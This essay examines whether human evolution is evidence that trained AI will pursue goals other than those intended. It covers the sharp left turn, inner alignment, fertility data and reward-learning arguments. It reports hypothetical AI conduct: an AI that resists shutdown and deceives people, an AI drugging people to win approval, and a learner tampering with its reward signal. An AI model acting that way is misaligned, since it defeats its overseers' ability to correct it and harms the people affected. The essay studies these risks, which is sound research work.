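In 2022 two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the same example to make much more confident predictions. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that an AI will at some point begin to do well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its good behaviour will not carry over. He calls this a *sharp left turn*, and human evolution is his "central analogy" for it. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they could not yet reason about fitness. When humans became able to reason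 about it, they still did not eat for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games. The company teaches the AI to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and the AI passes every test. The AI then becomes far more capable, but its training to accept shutdown stops working. It starts to resist being switched off and to deceive people when that is useful.

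He gives three reasons why skills should carry over and good behaviour should not. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, much as counting apples and counting pebbles teach the same arithmetic. Accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so nothing pushes an AI as strongly towards the particular goals its developers prefer. And an AI can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, by staying switched on, so it has a reason to get around its training to accept shutdown.

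Human history fits the first two reasons, because people became much better at reasoning without coming to care about inclusive fitness. It offers little support for the third, since nothing in natural selection corresponds to teaching a creature to accept being switched off.

Soares admits that he is mostly stating his view rather than arguing for it. He also grants that humans have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such problems and adjust their training, but he did not find the proposals of the time hopeful. He expects little new evidence before the turn, so he thinks people who doubt him will probably go on doubting until it is too late. That would make his prediction hard to test in advance, and it means the prediction relies heavily on human evolution, the one case that has already happened.

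### "The only case we know about"

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, appeared in the same year. Yudkowsky argues there that human behaviour diverged from reproductive fitness late in the rise of modern humans, which he says lasted roughly 50,000 years. The divergence came with a fast burst of new technology, including contraception, rather than with the start of farming some 40,000 years in. If AI follows the same course, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

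Yudkowsky argues that even training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not give it an internal representation of that function that it then pursues in new surroundings. He cites humans as evidence, calling them "the only case we know about".

His conclusion also depends on how many attempts people get. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that they will have to succeed on the first critical try. Evolution provides no evidence for that last premise, which is about the consequences of a failed attempt.

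Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they too use the taste for sugar, which people now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Selection shaped what people wanted only indirectly. Developers likewise cannot directly give an AI a desire to help people, so they have to reward outward signs, such as people's expressions of approval. An AI with more power over its surroundings might discover that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Or it might have acquired an odd preference whose satisfaction is as unlike human flourishing as sucralose is unlike sugar.

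In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, outer alignment has failed if the AI drugs people because it wants expressions of approval, since it is pursuing exactly what training rewarded and the developers rewarded the wrong thing. The odd preference is a failure of inner alignment, and only this failure resembles the human taste for sweetness.

### The weak argument and the strong one

Sotala thinks that people often run together two arguments from evolution. The weaker one goes roughly like this:

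1. Natural selection favoured human ancestors according to how much they contributed to later generations.
2. It produced human brains, which make plans to achieve goals.
3. Maximising inclusive fitness is not what most people plan for.
4. Therefore a process that selects for X can produce a mind that does not pursue X.

Sotala accepts this argument. Clara would object to its first step because she doubts that selection favours any single thing. But the argument also works with a more modest X. If selection favoured a taste for sweetness because it brought energy, people who choose sucralose are pursuing sweetness without the energy.

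The weak argument refutes the assumption that training on a reward must produce a system that pursues that reward. *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, calls this assumption the "naïve mirroring expectation". The pessimist thinks that refuting it settles the matter. The optimist agrees that the assumption is silly but remains optimistic because she thinks developers can learn which kinds of training produce which goals.

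The strong argument needs more steps:

1. In the only known case where an optimisation process produced general intelligence, the result did not pursue what the process had selected for.
2. AI training is similar enough for the same thing to happen by default.
3. The mismatch will do little visible harm until the AI is far more capable.
4. Developers will not find and correct it before then.
5. A very capable AI with almost any goal other than the intended one would cause a catastrophe.
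6. Therefore training a very capable AI will by default end in catastrophe.

Sotala found this stronger argument in the passages by Soares and Yudkowsky, though he acknowledges that they may not have meant it. He thinks the argument assumes that evolution consistently optimised for one thing. If evolution did not, the variety of human goals can be explained without a left turn.

One reader replied that the weak argument is enough, because the same goal can lead to very different actions when circumstances change. For most of history, people could do little about infectious disease. When they eradicated smallpox, an outside observer might have thought they had suddenly acquired a new drive. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and cheered, and that we would generally be pleased if an AI's goals carried over to new situations in that way. The smallpox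 example shows that behaviour can change enormously while goals stay the same, but whether the change is a disaster depends on the goals, so the weak argument is not enough for the strong conclusion.

A single case is also weak evidence for a claim about what happens by default. If we start by treating every possible frequency of mismatch as equally likely and then observe one mismatch in one trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a two in three chance of a mismatch in the next trial. That is high enough to worry about but well short of certainty, and the calculation assumes that AI training is another trial of the same kind.

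The fifth premise depends on how precisely an AI's goals have to match the intended ones. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that survival requires getting 100 bits of the AI's goals right. Goals picked at random would meet that requirement about once in 10³⁰ tries. The optimist suspects that a good approximation of the intended goals would keep much of the value. The history of human evolution can't settle this, because it isn't evidence about how good a future with an approximately aligned AI would be.

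### Gillen's reading of the book

The philosopher Will MacAskill summarised the book as arguing first that human inventions such as sucralose and contraception were unpredictable from an evolutionary standpoint and do not serve genetic fitness, and second that a superintelligence's goals will be just as unpredictable and misaligned. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen objected that this leaves out most of the argument. He reads the fourth chapter as using evolution, together with examples from AI, to support the single claim that the link between a training environment and the resulting preferences is complicated and not well understood by anyone. The book calls the unexpected effects "complications".

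Gillen thinks this claim shows only that fools shouldn't attempt alignment. To support a stronger conclusion, the book adds that some complications are hard to spot, some are hard to patch, and some appear only after an AI has thought and learned a great deal, reflected on and corrected itself, or built new AIs. From these premises, it concludes that removing every complication is unrealistically difficult at anything like the present level of understanding.

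Putting Gillen's reading together with the other versions gives a ladder of conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the rows above |
|---|---|
| Selection for X can produce a mind that does not pursue X | The human case |
| Developers cannot reliably predict what goals training will produce | Examples from AI, or a close enough resemblance between training and evolution |
| Careless developers will probably fail | Complications that matter and need skill to remove |
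| Even careful developers will probably fail at present | Complications that are hard to spot, hard to patch or late to appear |
| Catastrophe is the default | An AI powerful enough to make the remaining errors fatal, and developers who build it anyway |

The human case mainly supports the first two rows, and even the second is open to dispute. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun more than about gene frequencies. That seems plausible, but sucralose would have been much harder to predict. This unpredictability is more serious if developers need to know an AI's goals in detail than if they only need an outline.

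The fourth row needs the most additional support. By Gillen's account, the chapter gives a few brief examples of complications that are hard to spot and does not defend the claim that they are hard to patch. MacAskill's main objections concern these two premises. He pointed out, for instance, that developers can test an AI in many environments and look inside it, which would help them spot complications, and that they can shape it more finely than selection shapes an animal, which would help them patch what they find. Gillen replied that the odd behaviour of existing AI models shows that current techniques don't spot or patch complications well enough.

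Another participant doubted that many readers would understand the chapter as Gillen does. Gillen had applied the comparison with evolution to a single training run, before any human examines the result and makes changes. The participant did not remember the book explaining how the argument extends to developers who do examine and adjust the result. Gillen thought this mattered little for a general audience. Whether or not Yudkowsky and Soares intended his reading, it is a better argument than the two-step version because it makes clear which premises need defending.

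Another contribution defended the premise about late complications. Humans moved from surroundings with few options to ones with many, and a widely used AI may do the same. Developers can't easily test for this in advance, just as nobody could find out how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy by trying to convince them that they already were. This is a serious problem, but it has little to do with natural selection, since a government would face the same problem with a general whose loyalty it had tested only by giving him one battalion at a time.

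## Are humans misaligned with evolution?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it obvious that humans no longer serve what natural selection favoured in them. Other alignment writers hold nearly the opposite view. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) calls human evolution an enormous alignment success, and Sotala thinks people still mostly want what selection favoured in their ancestors. The two sides largely agree about the facts, such as how many children people have, but disagree about what to compare those facts with.

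### How many children people have

In the 1960s women had about five children each, according to Università Cattolica (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the current figure at 2.25. This is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to maintain its size in the long run. According to N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's people, are below that level.

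Global fertility may be below replacement too. The UN expects that to happen in about two decades, but Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has probably happened already, in a paper described by bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). They put the global replacement level nearer 2.2, because more children die young in poor countries. They project that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the United Nations (2024) expects it to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. PRB explains that the population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement because so many people are still of childbearing age.

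Low birth rates don't by themselves show that people are bad at leaving descendants. Mace's *When not to have another baby* describes a "Darwinian demon" that breeds at the maximum rate and would not succeed in the real world. Parents with many children have less food, time and money for each. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reports a trade-off between the number of children and their success among eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finns. Perhaps modern parents who have two children and give them every advantage end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who have six.

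Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea on 13,672 people born at the university hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used Swedish registers to find all of the cohort's biological descendants born by the end of 2009. By then, nearly all the grandchildren and many great-grandchildren had been born.

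Small families did give children a better start. Cohort members whose parents had one or two children got school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those whose parents had seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and earned more. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off, and much of it reached the cohort's own children and grandchildren.

It did not lead to more descendants. To estimate each cohort member's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues calculated how many more children each living descendant could expect at the birth and death rates of 2009. They multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which is 0.5 for a child and 0.25 for a grandchild, and added up the results. A grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children added 0.4. The total rose in a nearly straight line with the cohort member's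 number of children, across the whole range. It would have peaked at a middling number if smaller families had led to more descendants in the long run. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have left them the most descendants.

The study was observational, so people who had many children may have differed in other ways from those who had few. The cohort also comes from one part of one rich country. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that small families are a good long-term strategy for spreading genes. It fits better with a proposal by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, which Goodman and colleagues discuss. Kaplan thinks people evolved to strive for wealth and status, and to weigh having children against them, because wealth and status used to predict how many of one's children would survive and reproduce. In a rich country nearly all children survive,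 but raising one who can compete for a good job has become expensive. People still strive for status even though it no longer brings them extra descendants.

Sperm donation is a starker case. Some donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort, so a man who has only two children may be giving up 99 per cent of the offspring he could have had. If men wanted descendants as much as they want food, they would pay clinics to take their sperm. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue with a writer called TekhneMakre, Cannell points out that a few men go to great lengths to donate and have even broken the law. TekhneMakre replies that such men are very rare.

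Sotala's simpler explanation is that the environment where humans evolved had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a desire to use them. That is surely why most men aren't interested. But a man who wanted descendants for their own sake would be interested once he learned what sperm banks do, even without an inherited urge to visit them.

### Ten thousand times better than an ape

Cannell sets the expected success of a typical great ape species at 1 and scores humans at more than 10,000. This seems about right if we measure success by population. There are 8.2 billion humans and fewer than 820,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of more than 10,000 to 1.

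Cannell thinks that if evolution had failed to align an intelligent species, that species would have pursued its own ends, lost interest in reproducing and died out. He expects that archaeologists would then be digging up the cities of intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, but they have found none. He notes that we could not be here to discuss the matter if our own species had failed in this way, but we could still have found the ruins of others. However, ruins would also be missing if no other species ever became intelligent enough to build cities, in which case humans are the only trial so far and its outcome is not yet known.

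Cannell compares populations with populations, so he doesn't count childless people, or the many individuals with no interest in spreading their genes, as evidence against his view. In many species most individuals leave no offspring, and selection works by keeping what the others pass on.

Sotala looks at what people want rather than how many of them there are. In his view, selection gave humans many desires, including for sex, children and making art, and a complicated way of weighing them that depends on culture and circumstances. People still have these desires. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and infers that the other 78 per cent have or want them.

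He also doubts that contraception changed as much as Yudkowsky suggests. Sex alone was never enough to raise a child to adulthood, since a baby dies if nobody wants to look after it, and some hunter-gatherers have long limited their families by infanticide or neglect. Children are a burden to foragers, who have small families, but an asset to farmers, who have large ones. On this view, people in rich countries are weighing the burden of children much as foragers did. One reader objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Sotala replied that he hadn't meant they were equivalent. The objection weakens the comparison, since an easy, safe method will change behaviour more than a dangerous, exhausting and terrible one.

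A blogger who attacked the evolution argument in January 2026 goes further and says that most people do want their genes to spread, whether or not they would put it that way. The blogger argues that selection favours heritable traits, not copies of a molecule. If copies of the molecule counted, an animal could do better by packing spare genomes into every cell, and human red blood cells would keep their nuclei. So people who hope for a future full of people like themselves want roughly what selection favours. The blogger also suggests that a stronger urge to breed might have left our ancestors less time to look after their communities and think about the world, which might have meant no industrial revolution and far fewer people. The blogger admits that this is speculative, and even if it is true, it shows only that a moderate urge had good results for the species, not that anyone was aiming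 at those results.

### Why a large population may not settle it

TekhneMakre's main objection to Cannell is that selection does not favour large populations. As with the defectors, a gene will spread if its carriers have slightly more offspring than other animals, even if each copy reduces everyone's number of offspring, and even if the species then dies out.

Cannell replies that species and local groups also compete, so a group ruined by a selfish gene loses out to others, and that organisms have evolved defences against many such genes. TekhneMakre thinks this competition between groups contributed very little to the design of humans. He adds that no search can ever go wrong if we look through a huge number of things, pick the most extreme result and then say it was what we were looking for all along.

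That is a fair complaint, but humanity as a whole can't do well or badly by TekhneMakre's own measure. He says that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool. If every couple had ten children who all survived, the population would grow rapidly, but no gene would increase its share. His measure can be used to compare people with other people, and Cannell's to compare a species with other species, so each of them could be right about his own comparison.

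Population growth is also weak evidence of what people were trying to do. They took up farming and medicine because they wanted to eat and stay alive, and more children survived as a result. TekhneMakre argues that we learn what people want by watching what they do once such needs no longer constrain them. As countries have grown richer, people have generally had fewer children, though not purely by preference. The Statesman's *India's fertility rate falls below replacement level; economic concerns major factor* describes a UN agency's study of childbearing in 14 countries, and its headline gives money worries as a major reason for having fewer children.

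Sotala claims that old desires persist, but his reader used the smallpox example to object that an old motive can lead to entirely new actions. This is truer of some drives than of others. The drive to breathe almost completely determines what a person does, whereas curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible and now also leads them to build rockets.

Sotala answers that even ancestors whose values seem remote from ours would still recognise the motive. A warrior from an ancient tribe might find office life contemptible, but he would understand a story about two tribes racing each other to the moon for glory. He might also come to like modern society if he saw that it offered other ways to win respect and love.

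Both of them can be right, as the Swedish families show. Parents have always wanted their children to do well. Where the main danger was hunger, that meant feeding them. In twentieth-century Sweden, it could mean having only two children, so that both could stay at school. The warrior would understand these parents' reasons, but they would still leave fewer descendants than neighbours with six children.

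### Does the future count?

Cannell wants to judge by history alone. He rightly objects that it is circular to predict that humans will fail by fitness because AI will wipe them out, and then to use that failure as evidence that AI is dangerous. But TekhneMakre's prediction doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. He says that he and, he imagines, others hope to end the present arrangement in which DNA gets copied, and that they would be revolted by a world populated only by copies of themselves. People's current hopes are evidence of what they would do with more power, even though they have not yet done it.

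One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay pointed out that evolution so far fits many different objectives equally well. One objective counts DNA molecules, and another counts copies of the information in them, wherever it is stored. The two have always gone together until now, so we can't tell which to use by counting the present population. They could differ if people one day copied their minds onto computers and stopped having bodies. A world of digital minds would score zero on the first measure, but it could be the greatest success yet on the second if people kept a record of their DNA sequence and copied it billions of times.

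Selection could also change people in the meantime. If a strong wish for children is partly inherited, it should become more common, because people who have it will leave more descendants. Cannell thinks genes for consciously wanting descendants would spread if other drives stopped working. This would take many generations, while technology and culture can change within one. Population forecasts have also changed quickly. The United Nations now gives an 80 per cent probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier.

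### The doctor and the eight billion

Consider a doctor of 55 who decided not to have children. She has spent her career treating other people's, and she once gave her sister the money that allowed her to have a third child. We can judge her, and humanity as a whole, in at least four ways:

| Yardstick | The doctor | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Gene copies | Low | Very high |
| The best possible | Very low | Unknown |
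| Stated desires | She wants her patients to recover | Most people want children, but few want as many descendants as possible |
| The ancestral environment | Probably good | Probably good |

The doctor's score for gene copies is not quite zero. By Hamilton's rule, her sister's extra child counts as half a child of her own, with nothing subtracted because the gift did not reduce the doctor's own number of offspring. Her patients add nothing unless they are relatives. Humanity scores very high because there are 8.2 billion of us, and Cannell relies on this result.

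The doctor does badly compared with the best she could have done. She could probably have raised several children, and the Swedish data suggest that each would have added to her long-term fitness. The best possible result for humanity is much harder to identify. More births now might lead to famine later. A species in which everyone tried to maximise their own fitness might even be smaller than ours, because its members could gain at one another's expense, as the defectors did. So it is reasonable to claim that individual humans do far worse than fitness-maximisers would, but it doesn't follow that eight billion fitness-maximisers would produce a larger population.

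The doctor does not pursue fitness at all, judging by what she says she wants. Neither do most parents, who want children but would not trade the two they have for 20 babies born to strangers but carrying the parents' genes. Stated desires can mislead. Cannell suggests that the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and legacies expressed a real drive to have descendants, and people may keep track of bloodlines and legacies without admitting it. But a drive to have some descendants is very different from a drive to have as many as possible.

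The weak argument from evolution depends on this comparison, which holds even if Clara is right that natural selection has no target. During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to agree with her that natural selection has no goals that anyone could betray. He therefore stopped calling humans misaligned with evolution and called them "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected them for one thing and they pursue another.

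The doctor might have done well in the environment where humans evolved. Fifty thousand years ago she would have had no reliable contraception, and many of the sick people she cared for would have been her relatives. Sotala's argument establishes that most people's drives would also have worked well there. But this is to be expected, since selection shaped those drives in that environment. Judging people only by how their drives would work there is like testing the maze agent of Hubinger and colleagues only in mazes with red doors. If the doors are blue, an agent that still pursues red things has kept its old goal unchanged but fails to reach the door.

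Sotala could answer that training favoured red things all along, and that only the programmers thought it favoured doors. Evolution had no programmers, so no one's intentions were frustrated. AI developers do have a goal in mind, so they would still have a problem if the AI kept a goal they never meant to give it.

Cannell's high score for humanity also depends on there being many humans. Among eight billion people, those who want large families make up for the doctor, but nobody would if she ruled the world alone. In the dialogue, he considers what would have happened if one medieval person had suddenly taken over the world by magic and remade it to suit themselves. He thinks there is a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness. He thinks a sudden takeover by a single AI is unlikely, but concedes that if it happened, his comparison would no longer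 hold and the chance of disaster would be high.

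## Does AI training resemble evolution, breeding or learning within a lifetime?

Cannell and TekhneMakre disagreed about how well humans had turned out, but both compared AI training to natural selection. Other alignment writers think this is the wrong comparison. A person's wants also depend on decades of learning, in which the brain changes in response to its own rewards. This learning may be closer to how a neural network is trained. Training might also resemble dog breeding, since breeders and AI developers both have a result in mind.

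| | AI training | Evolution | Lifetime learning | Breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | Training algorithm | Natural selection | The brain's learning rules | The breeder |
| What it selects or changes | A network's weights | Genomes | Synapses | Genomes |
| Criterion | A loss or reward that developers choose | Reproductive success | Rewards built into the brain | Traits the breeder wants |
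| Resulting goals | Whatever the trained model pursues | Human desires in general | One person's likes and aims | A dog's attachment to people |

Each comparison makes different facts relevant. If training is like evolution, it matters that people use contraception even though natural selection favours reproduction. If it is like breeding, we should ask how often spaniels bite despite being bred partly for good temperament. If it is like learning within a lifetime, we should ask how a child whose brain rewards sweetness comes to love one particular bakery.

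### Searching for a learner

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm turns pixels into moves, and an outer algorithm, probably involving gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Similarly, the brain runs an algorithm that turns sensory input into movements, and natural selection edited that algorithm over many generations.

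Brains learn things that natural selection never put there. No genome contains chess or Portuguese, but human genomes build brains that can learn both. Evolution is therefore more like searching for a learning algorithm than using one.

Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence to be a learning algorithm too, because it should understand a subject better after reading a book about it. He points out that people, rather than an automated search, invented all the familiar learning algorithms, and he expects people to write this one as well. In that case, designing the algorithm corresponds to natural selection, and training it corresponds to growing up. One reader objected that general methods with a lot of computing power have often overtaken human design, and that some researchers want computers to generate their own learning algorithms. If those researchers succeed, AI development will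 resemble evolution more closely.

The difference also shows in how scientists build evolution into models of neural networks. Midler and Vazquez (2026) contrast two methods. The first, a genetic algorithm, tests a population of networks, copies the best ones and adds random noise to the copies' weights. It can learn complex tasks about as well as gradient descent, but the networks improve only through selection, as if an animal's synapses never changed after birth. In the second, evolution sets a network's starting point and the network learns from there, which is much closer to how animals work.

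In *The evolution argument sucks*, the blogger who defended humanity's record in January 2026 uses this difference to attack the whole comparison. Evolution produces a type of organism, the blogger argues, whereas training produces one particular AI. Like Turner, the blogger thinks a genome cannot specify a goal as abstract as genetic fitness. If so, natural selection's failure to instil that goal is very weak evidence about training, which sets a network's weights directly. It might show that developers could not give an AI the right goals just by choosing its architecture and a few settings such as the learning rate, but nobody is trying to do that.

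Defenders of the comparison can call this objection a quibble, since it doesn't refute the weak argument from evolution. The blogger accepts that argument, so the two sides disagree only about whether evolution supports anything stronger.

### Were our ancestors the training run?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the usual evolution analogy is wrong about how humans were trained. In that analogy, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and humans then met a new environment that included condoms and ice cream. But a brain learns throughout life from rewards and from errors in its predictions. On his view, an ancient forager and a modern office worker are the products of two training runs with the same kind of system and different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

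When a girl tries ice cream for the first time, it triggers a reward, and afterwards she wants more. Her own brain learned this taste in the modern world where she lives, not on the savannah.

Pope is right about the girl's learned taste, but natural selection shaped her brain's reward for sugar and fat before she was born, in environments where such foods were scarce. They are now easy to buy, so there is still a distribution shift, although it affects her reward function rather than what she learned from it. This matters for AI because developers write a model's reward function and can change it between training runs, which nobody can do with the girl's.

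The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) was not reassured, arguing in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that if a system's goals depend so heavily on the details of its training, they could change whenever developers train a more capable system on new data with new methods. Pope found this reply baffling, because he could not see where else a system's goals would come from. Developers can influence an AI's goals by choosing the data and training conditions that determine them, but this helps only as far as they know which data and conditions lead to which goals.

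### Landmines as hubcaps

Pope also argues against Soares's sharp left turn. Humans made enormous progress in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and Pope thinks culture completely explains this progress.

In most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Pope calculates that even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. The calculation assumes that an update in one brain is worth at least as much as a step of selection, which is hard to check. But it shows how much learning was lost before culture preserved any of it.

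AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, rather than on training millions of small ones and throwing each away. Pope argues that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately create an inner learning process whose objective leaves out what people want,
2. give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the process that created it, and
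3. let it run without supervision.

He compares this to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars sometimes explode, but the only lesson for other carmakers is not to use landmines.

Mowshowitz replies that these conditions are too strict. Nobody has to create the inner process deliberately, and it doesn't have to be a billion times more powerful if it is better at what matters. Supervision can also exist and still fail. Reproductive success has always limited culture (celibate religious communities, for example, could not grow by having children), but it has not kept culture aimed at reproduction. If the clowns had become the world's leading carmaker, that would be a good reason to worry about carmakers in general.

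Pope replied that he had listed the conditions for repeating the human leap for the same reasons, not every way an AI could go wrong. A reader of the exchange suggested that AI models that reason at length about a hard problem already come close to meeting these conditions. Such a model can take thousands of steps between weight updates, though this is far fewer than Pope's billion.

The underlying disagreement is about whether the human case is evidence that optimisation has a general tendency to produce sharp left turns. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this tendency exists. If humans were certain to have a sharp left turn with the tendency, and had only a 1 per cent chance of one without it, then the human case raises the probability of the tendency to 99 per cent. Pope thinks culture would have caused the human leap even without such a tendency, so the probability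 stays at 50 per cent.

Mowshowitz asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Everyone would then have less reason to expect a sharp left turn from AI, so he argues that what actually happened must be a reason to expect one. He is right unless humans were certain to make a leap even without a general tendency towards such leaps, but the effect may be small. If humans had a 90 per cent chance of a leap without that tendency, the human case raises the probability that the tendency exists only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Pope regards the imagined history as close to impossible, so for him the effect is even smaller.

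Pope accepts that AI could progress very fast for other reasons, for example if AI systems help with AI research or collect their own training data. He expects existing ways of controlling AI to keep working through such progress, because methods developed for one kind of model have mostly carried over to the next with ordinary engineering. Mowshowitz objects that those models all had similar abilities, whereas the dispute is about whether the methods will fail on much more capable ones. Human evolution can't settle this, because nobody was trying to keep our ancestors' goals fixed as their abilities grew.

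### Growing up as training

Developers often train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict how people would rate an AI's answers, and use its scores as the reward. If AI training is compared to learning within a lifetime, the brain's reward circuits correspond to the reward model, and a person's learned values correspond to the trained AI's goals. A reader of *The evolution argument sucks* recommended this comparison because brains and language models both start with many roughly random connections, change them through prediction and reward, and learn from a lot of language. The same reader considered experiments on AI models better evidence than any comparison.

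In another discussion, the two sides tried to judge the comparisons by how much they predict. Supporters of the evolution comparison noted that species adapted to one niche do badly outside it, much as networks can fit their training data too closely. Species also lose structures that are no longer useful, and networks trained on a new task often lose their skill at an old one. A critic answered that people had found these parallels after the fact, whereas the brain had inspired designs such as networks that process images in small overlapping patches. This is some evidence that networks resemble brains more than evolving populations, but a comparison that helps people design networks is not necessarily a good guide to the networks' goals.

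Lifetime learning also supplies many more cases than evolution. As far as we know, evolution has produced only one species that builds computers, while billions of people have grown up and acquired goals. Because these people have nearly the same reward circuits, they show how much goals can vary when the built-in rewards are similar. For example, a surgeon and a gang member may both have brains that reward social approval. For the same reason, these people are not independent tests of different reward functions.

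One participant in that discussion used a story about a designer called Ev to show that the comparison isn't necessarily reassuring. Ev lives 100,000 years ago and wants humans to have many descendants. She gives them brains that learn, makes injury unpleasant, and makes sweet food rewarding, especially when they are hungry. She tests them on the savannah, corrects some faults and then leaves them alone. Today, some humans avoid walking under ladders, explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house, or take drugs to suppress the hunger she built in.

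Natural selection plays no part in this story, and Ev chose every reward for a good reason, but she still could not have predicted these results in detail. She might have predicted that people would like sweet food, fear injury and want to explore. So if training resembles growing up, developers may be able to foresee the outline of an AI's goals but not how it will pursue them once it has new technology. They could do better than Ev, who checked only once in 100,000 years, by checking on the AI more often.

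### Does a learner want its reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that even a system trained entirely on reward need not pursue reward. A standard learning rule shows why. Suppose a program in a maze turns right with probability p and left otherwise. Its tendency to turn right is θ, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). After it turns right and receives a reward R, the rule changes θ by

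Δθ = αR(1 − p)

where α is the learning rate. If p is 0.5, α is 0.4 and R is 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.2, and the program will turn right about 55 per cent of the time. The reward has strengthened the turn that came before it. The program doesn't need to represent reward for this to happen.

Suppose the maze also contains a switch that would set the reward counter to 1,000. If the program never pressed it during training, reward never strengthened the tendency to press it. The fully trained program might pass the switch every day, even though pressing it would earn more reward than a lifetime of correct turns. Similarly, Olds and Milner's rats did not seek the current before they had felt it.

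Critics reply that this holds only for learners that repeat what has worked. A more capable learner may use a model of the world to predict the results of actions it has never tried, and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. It could work out what the switch does and press it. One critic, who had studied dopamine, thinks people already plan this way, but badly. Someone may refuse a lifetime of perfect simulated pleasure because the thought of abandoning their family is so vivid and unpleasant. If that is right, a better planner would come closer to pursuing reward itself.

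Another participant doubted this, because many very intelligent people understand exactly what would give them pleasure and still care more about other things. They can adopt a goal because it appeals to them and keep pursuing it after it stops feeling good.

The answer seems to depend on how the planner compares its options. If it predicts the reward signal and chooses whatever maximizes it, Turner's argument doesn't rule out that it will press the switch. If it scores imagined outcomes by what it has learned to value, such as reaching the end of the maze, it can understand what the switch does and still have no reason to press it. Balleine's rats behaved more like the second kind of planner, since they kept working for a food according to its remembered value until they had tasted it again. Developers need to know which kind they have, because a planner that pursues the signal has a reason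 to tamper with whatever produces it.

### A learner inside the learner

Training can also produce a system that does some learning of its own. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, reported using a reinforcement-learning algorithm to train recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them and so preserves traces of earlier inputs. They trained the networks on series of similar tasks. One task was based on an experiment in which monkeys chose between two images by looking at one, and each image had some chance of bringing juice. Those chances changed from time to time, so the monkeys had to keep adjusting their choices to do well.

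After training, Wang and colleagues fixed the network's weights. The network still improved at a new task while doing it, because its activity kept changing in response to its past choices and rewards. Slow learning through weight changes had produced a faster kind of learning that relied on activity alone. The researchers proposed that, similarly, dopamine gradually trains the connections of an animal's prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and that the cortex then learns quickly through its activity.

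Some readers took this as evidence that training easily produces mesa-optimisers. A critic replied that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. If a player can't see which image is better, it has to use what happened on earlier tries, so any well-trained player will adapt. It could do so with a very simple rule, such as choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise choosing the image that had the best results over the last ten tries. Others pointed to later research suggesting that these networks keep track of probabilities almost as well as an ideal statistician would. That is more sophisticated than the simple rule, but it still isn't the kind of search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimiser. The experiment shows that training can create a new learner, but not whether that learner has an objective of its own.

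Byrnes did not find the proposal about the brain very helpful. He prefers to call the learning part of the brain a "steered optimiser" rather than a mesa-optimiser, because the reward circuits keep correcting it throughout life. He also doubts that a really good optimiser would appear in a network on its own. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo searches through possible moves because its programmers wrote the search.

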